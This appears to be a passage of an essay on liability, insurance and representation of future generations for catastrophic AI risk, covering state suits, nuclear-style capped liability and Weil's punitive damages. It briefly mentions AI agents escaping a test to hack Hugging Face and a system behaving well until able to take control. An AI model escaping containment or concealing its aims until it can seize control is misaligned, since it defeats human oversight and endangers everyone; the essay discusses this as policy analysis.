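California's suit is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it concerns danger to people who may never have used the product. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. This objection has some merit, since none of these ten suits would directly restrain OpenAI's rivals.

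Each attorney general also answers to voters or officials in one state. They can settle on terms that suit that state's residents, and they have no duty to people in Nairobi or to anyone born in 2150.

### Speaking for future people

Someone alive today has to speak for people who don't yet exist. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the law professor John Bliss studies lawyers who try to reduce existential risks, including those from AI. People born in 2150 can't give instructions to a lawyer working in 2026, reject a settlement or hire somebody else, as ordinary clients can.

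A lawyer who claims to act for future people also has to guess what they would want. They would presumably want humanity to survive, which might favour a pause, but they might also want to inherit the medicines and wealth that a pause would delay. If the AI systems of 2150 are conscious, they might need separate representation. These problems don't rule out representing future people, but they give the representatives a great deal of freedom to present their own views as those of their clients.

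Some legal systems have tried to represent future generations. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and generations not yet born. It was easier to allow the suit because the children had their own interest in the forests. Children could sue over AI on the same basis, since many of them may still be alive in 2100. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can examine the decisions of public bodies and recommend changes but cannot overrule them.

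A group of legal and human rights experts adopted the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* in 2023. The principles argue that governments already have duties to people who will live later, because human rights treaties contain no time limit. They also call for ways to represent those people in decisions. The principles are not a treaty and are not legally binding.

Their definition of future generations covers generations that do not yet exist but *will* exist. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship would violate the rights of such people, but if AI killed everyone, there would be no future generations in this sense. Read literally, the definition protects people from inheriting a ruined world but not from never being born. Narveson and Sidgwick disagree on this same point, and the experts could hardly have extended the protection that far without taking a side in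 a dispute that philosophers have not settled.

UN member states were more cautious in their *Declaration on Future Generations* of September 2024. They promised to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations and consider them when making policy, but created no enforceable rights. A special envoy like the one the UN Secretary-General proposed could press governments to keep the promise, but could not take a developer to court.

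### What a developer could pay

If nobody can stop the risk in advance, the victims' last resort is compensation, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Even in a catastrophe with survivors, victims could recover no more than the developer and its insurers had.

Anthropic warned investors in the registration statement for its initial public offering that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage, and Irreplaceable Education Fund cites it from page 53 of the amended version of November 10, 2026. Anthropic added that it might be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

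Companies have good reason to list every conceivable danger in such documents, because investors may sue over one that was left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists are common. The warning is therefore not a forecast of catastrophe, but it is consistent with how little insurance developers have managed to buy. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million per life, that would cover about 25 deaths, half the number in California's definition of a catastrophe.

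Developers' own assets are much larger. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in autumn 2026. Courts do not set damages using the value of a statistical life, but the figure gives an idea of scale:

| Deaths | Anthropic's $131 billion per death |
|---|---|
| 11,000 | About $11.9 million |
| 1 million | $131,000 |
| 8.2 billion | $16 |

Victims might not receive all of it. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, by thezvi's count, and if the company went bankrupt, its suppliers would want some of the same money.

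This limit on compensation also weakens the incentive to be careful. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a developer with $131 billion could be made to pay no more for an accident that kills everyone than for one that does $200 billion of damage. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Liability can make it careful about ordinary accidents, but gives it no extra financial reason to prevent the worst ones.

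Insurance normally works by pooling independent risks. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident this year. An insurer can expect about ten claims and charge accordingly. If all the hospitals use copies of one AI model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing everywhere at once, the average is still ten claims a year. But the insurer now has a 999-in-1,000 chance of receiving no claims this year and a 1-in-1,000 chance of receiving 10,000 together, which would probably bankrupt it. It also has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate that chance.

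### Capped liability with the state behind it

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage from a reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection from liability for the rest. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry could owe for one accident. At first the government promised to pay up to $500 million on top of private insurance.

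Today the owners of American reactors pay for most of the system. They buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Compensation beyond $16 billion depends on Congress.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic events, so victims would not need to prove carelessness. Victims could claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers, and its liability would be capped. Developers would have to buy insurance up to that cap. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, monitor the developers they cover and press for stricter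 regulation, because they would lose money if standards were poor.

A liability cap of $16 billion would be about an eighth of what Anthropic had on hand, so it would protect the company's shareholders more than victims. Any cap also shifts part of the cost to other people, which may encourage developers to take more risk. Defenders of the nuclear system can answer that bankruptcy also limits what a company pays, and that compulsory insurance at least guarantees some money quickly.

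The 2011 accident at Fukushima shows who pays beyond that point. Japan put no limit on the operator's liability, but the company could not afford the bill and the government had to rescue it. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, which is more than ten times today's American limit. When a state steps in, its taxpayers bear the cost, and many of them may be victims of the accident. Victims abroad are worse off, since no foreign government is obliged to rescue them.

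People who live beside a nuclear reactor know that they do, which matters for consent. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court let people who lived near planned plants challenge the liability cap, but upheld the cap. An AI model has no equivalent group of neighbours, so it is harder to say who should be able to bring such a challenge or attend a local hearing.

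Trout recognises that private insurance can't cover extinction. A second paper from 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure these risks and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on the danger it poses. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities and be rewarded for honest answers. The fees could pay for safety research. Nobody would collect compensation after extinction, but charging developers beforehand would give them a reason to prevent it.

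Such fees could be enormous. If we value eight billion lives at $10 million each, extinction costs $80 quadrillion. A developer with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it in a given year would owe $80 billion. That is more than Anthropic's entire revenue, which according to thezvi was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. A one-in-a-billion chance would cost $80 million, which any frontier developer could easily afford. No panel of experts can reliably distinguish these two probabilities, yet whether the company could stay in business would depend on which one was used.

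### Paying before the worst happens

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts, rather than a government scheme, to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that nobody can sue after the worst disasters, but that a dangerous system may cause a smaller accident first. Weil proposes that courts then add punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that the developer risked, even if the developer had no malicious intent.

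In a simple version, let *p* be the chance of the uncompensable catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, and *a* the chance of the smaller accident. The developer pays only if the smaller accident happens, so the extra damages must be

D = (p × H) / a

for the expected payment to equal the expected harm. With the same value of $80 quadrillion for extinction, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of extinction | Chance of the smaller accident | Extra damages |
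|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% | $800 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | $8 trillion |

Anthropic could pay only the first sum. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, which could raise the amount they can pay, but insurers may not be able to cover the larger sums either. The method therefore works best when the risk of extinction is very small or warnings are likely.

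There may be no smaller accident to serve as a warning, because an AI system might behave well until it could take control. The second row of the table shows how quickly the damages grow as the smaller accident becomes rarer. The accident also has to reveal something about the larger danger. A lawsuit over a chatbot's bad medical advice probably wouldn't, but the attack on Hugging Face might, since agents that escape from a test and hack another company have something in common with a system that escapes for good.

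American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, even the $8 billion in the first row would be 80 times that amount. The Court also ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, but Weil's damages would reflect a danger to everyone alive. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by imposing the charge as a fee or tax, as Trout suggests, instead of leaving it to juries.

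Large penalties for near misses could also encourage developers to hide them. A company that expected to pay billions after reporting an escape would have a strong reason to call it a minor fault. Weil's proposal would therefore need strict reporting duties and outside inspectors, or at least much lower damages for companies that reported promptly.

Punitive damages would also go to the wrong people unless legislators changed the usual rules. They normally go to whoever brought the case, so Hugging Face could receive billions of dollars for a danger that eight billion people had faced. Some American states already take a share of such awards for public funds. A state could spend its share on safety research, which would help people everywhere, including those who could never have sued.
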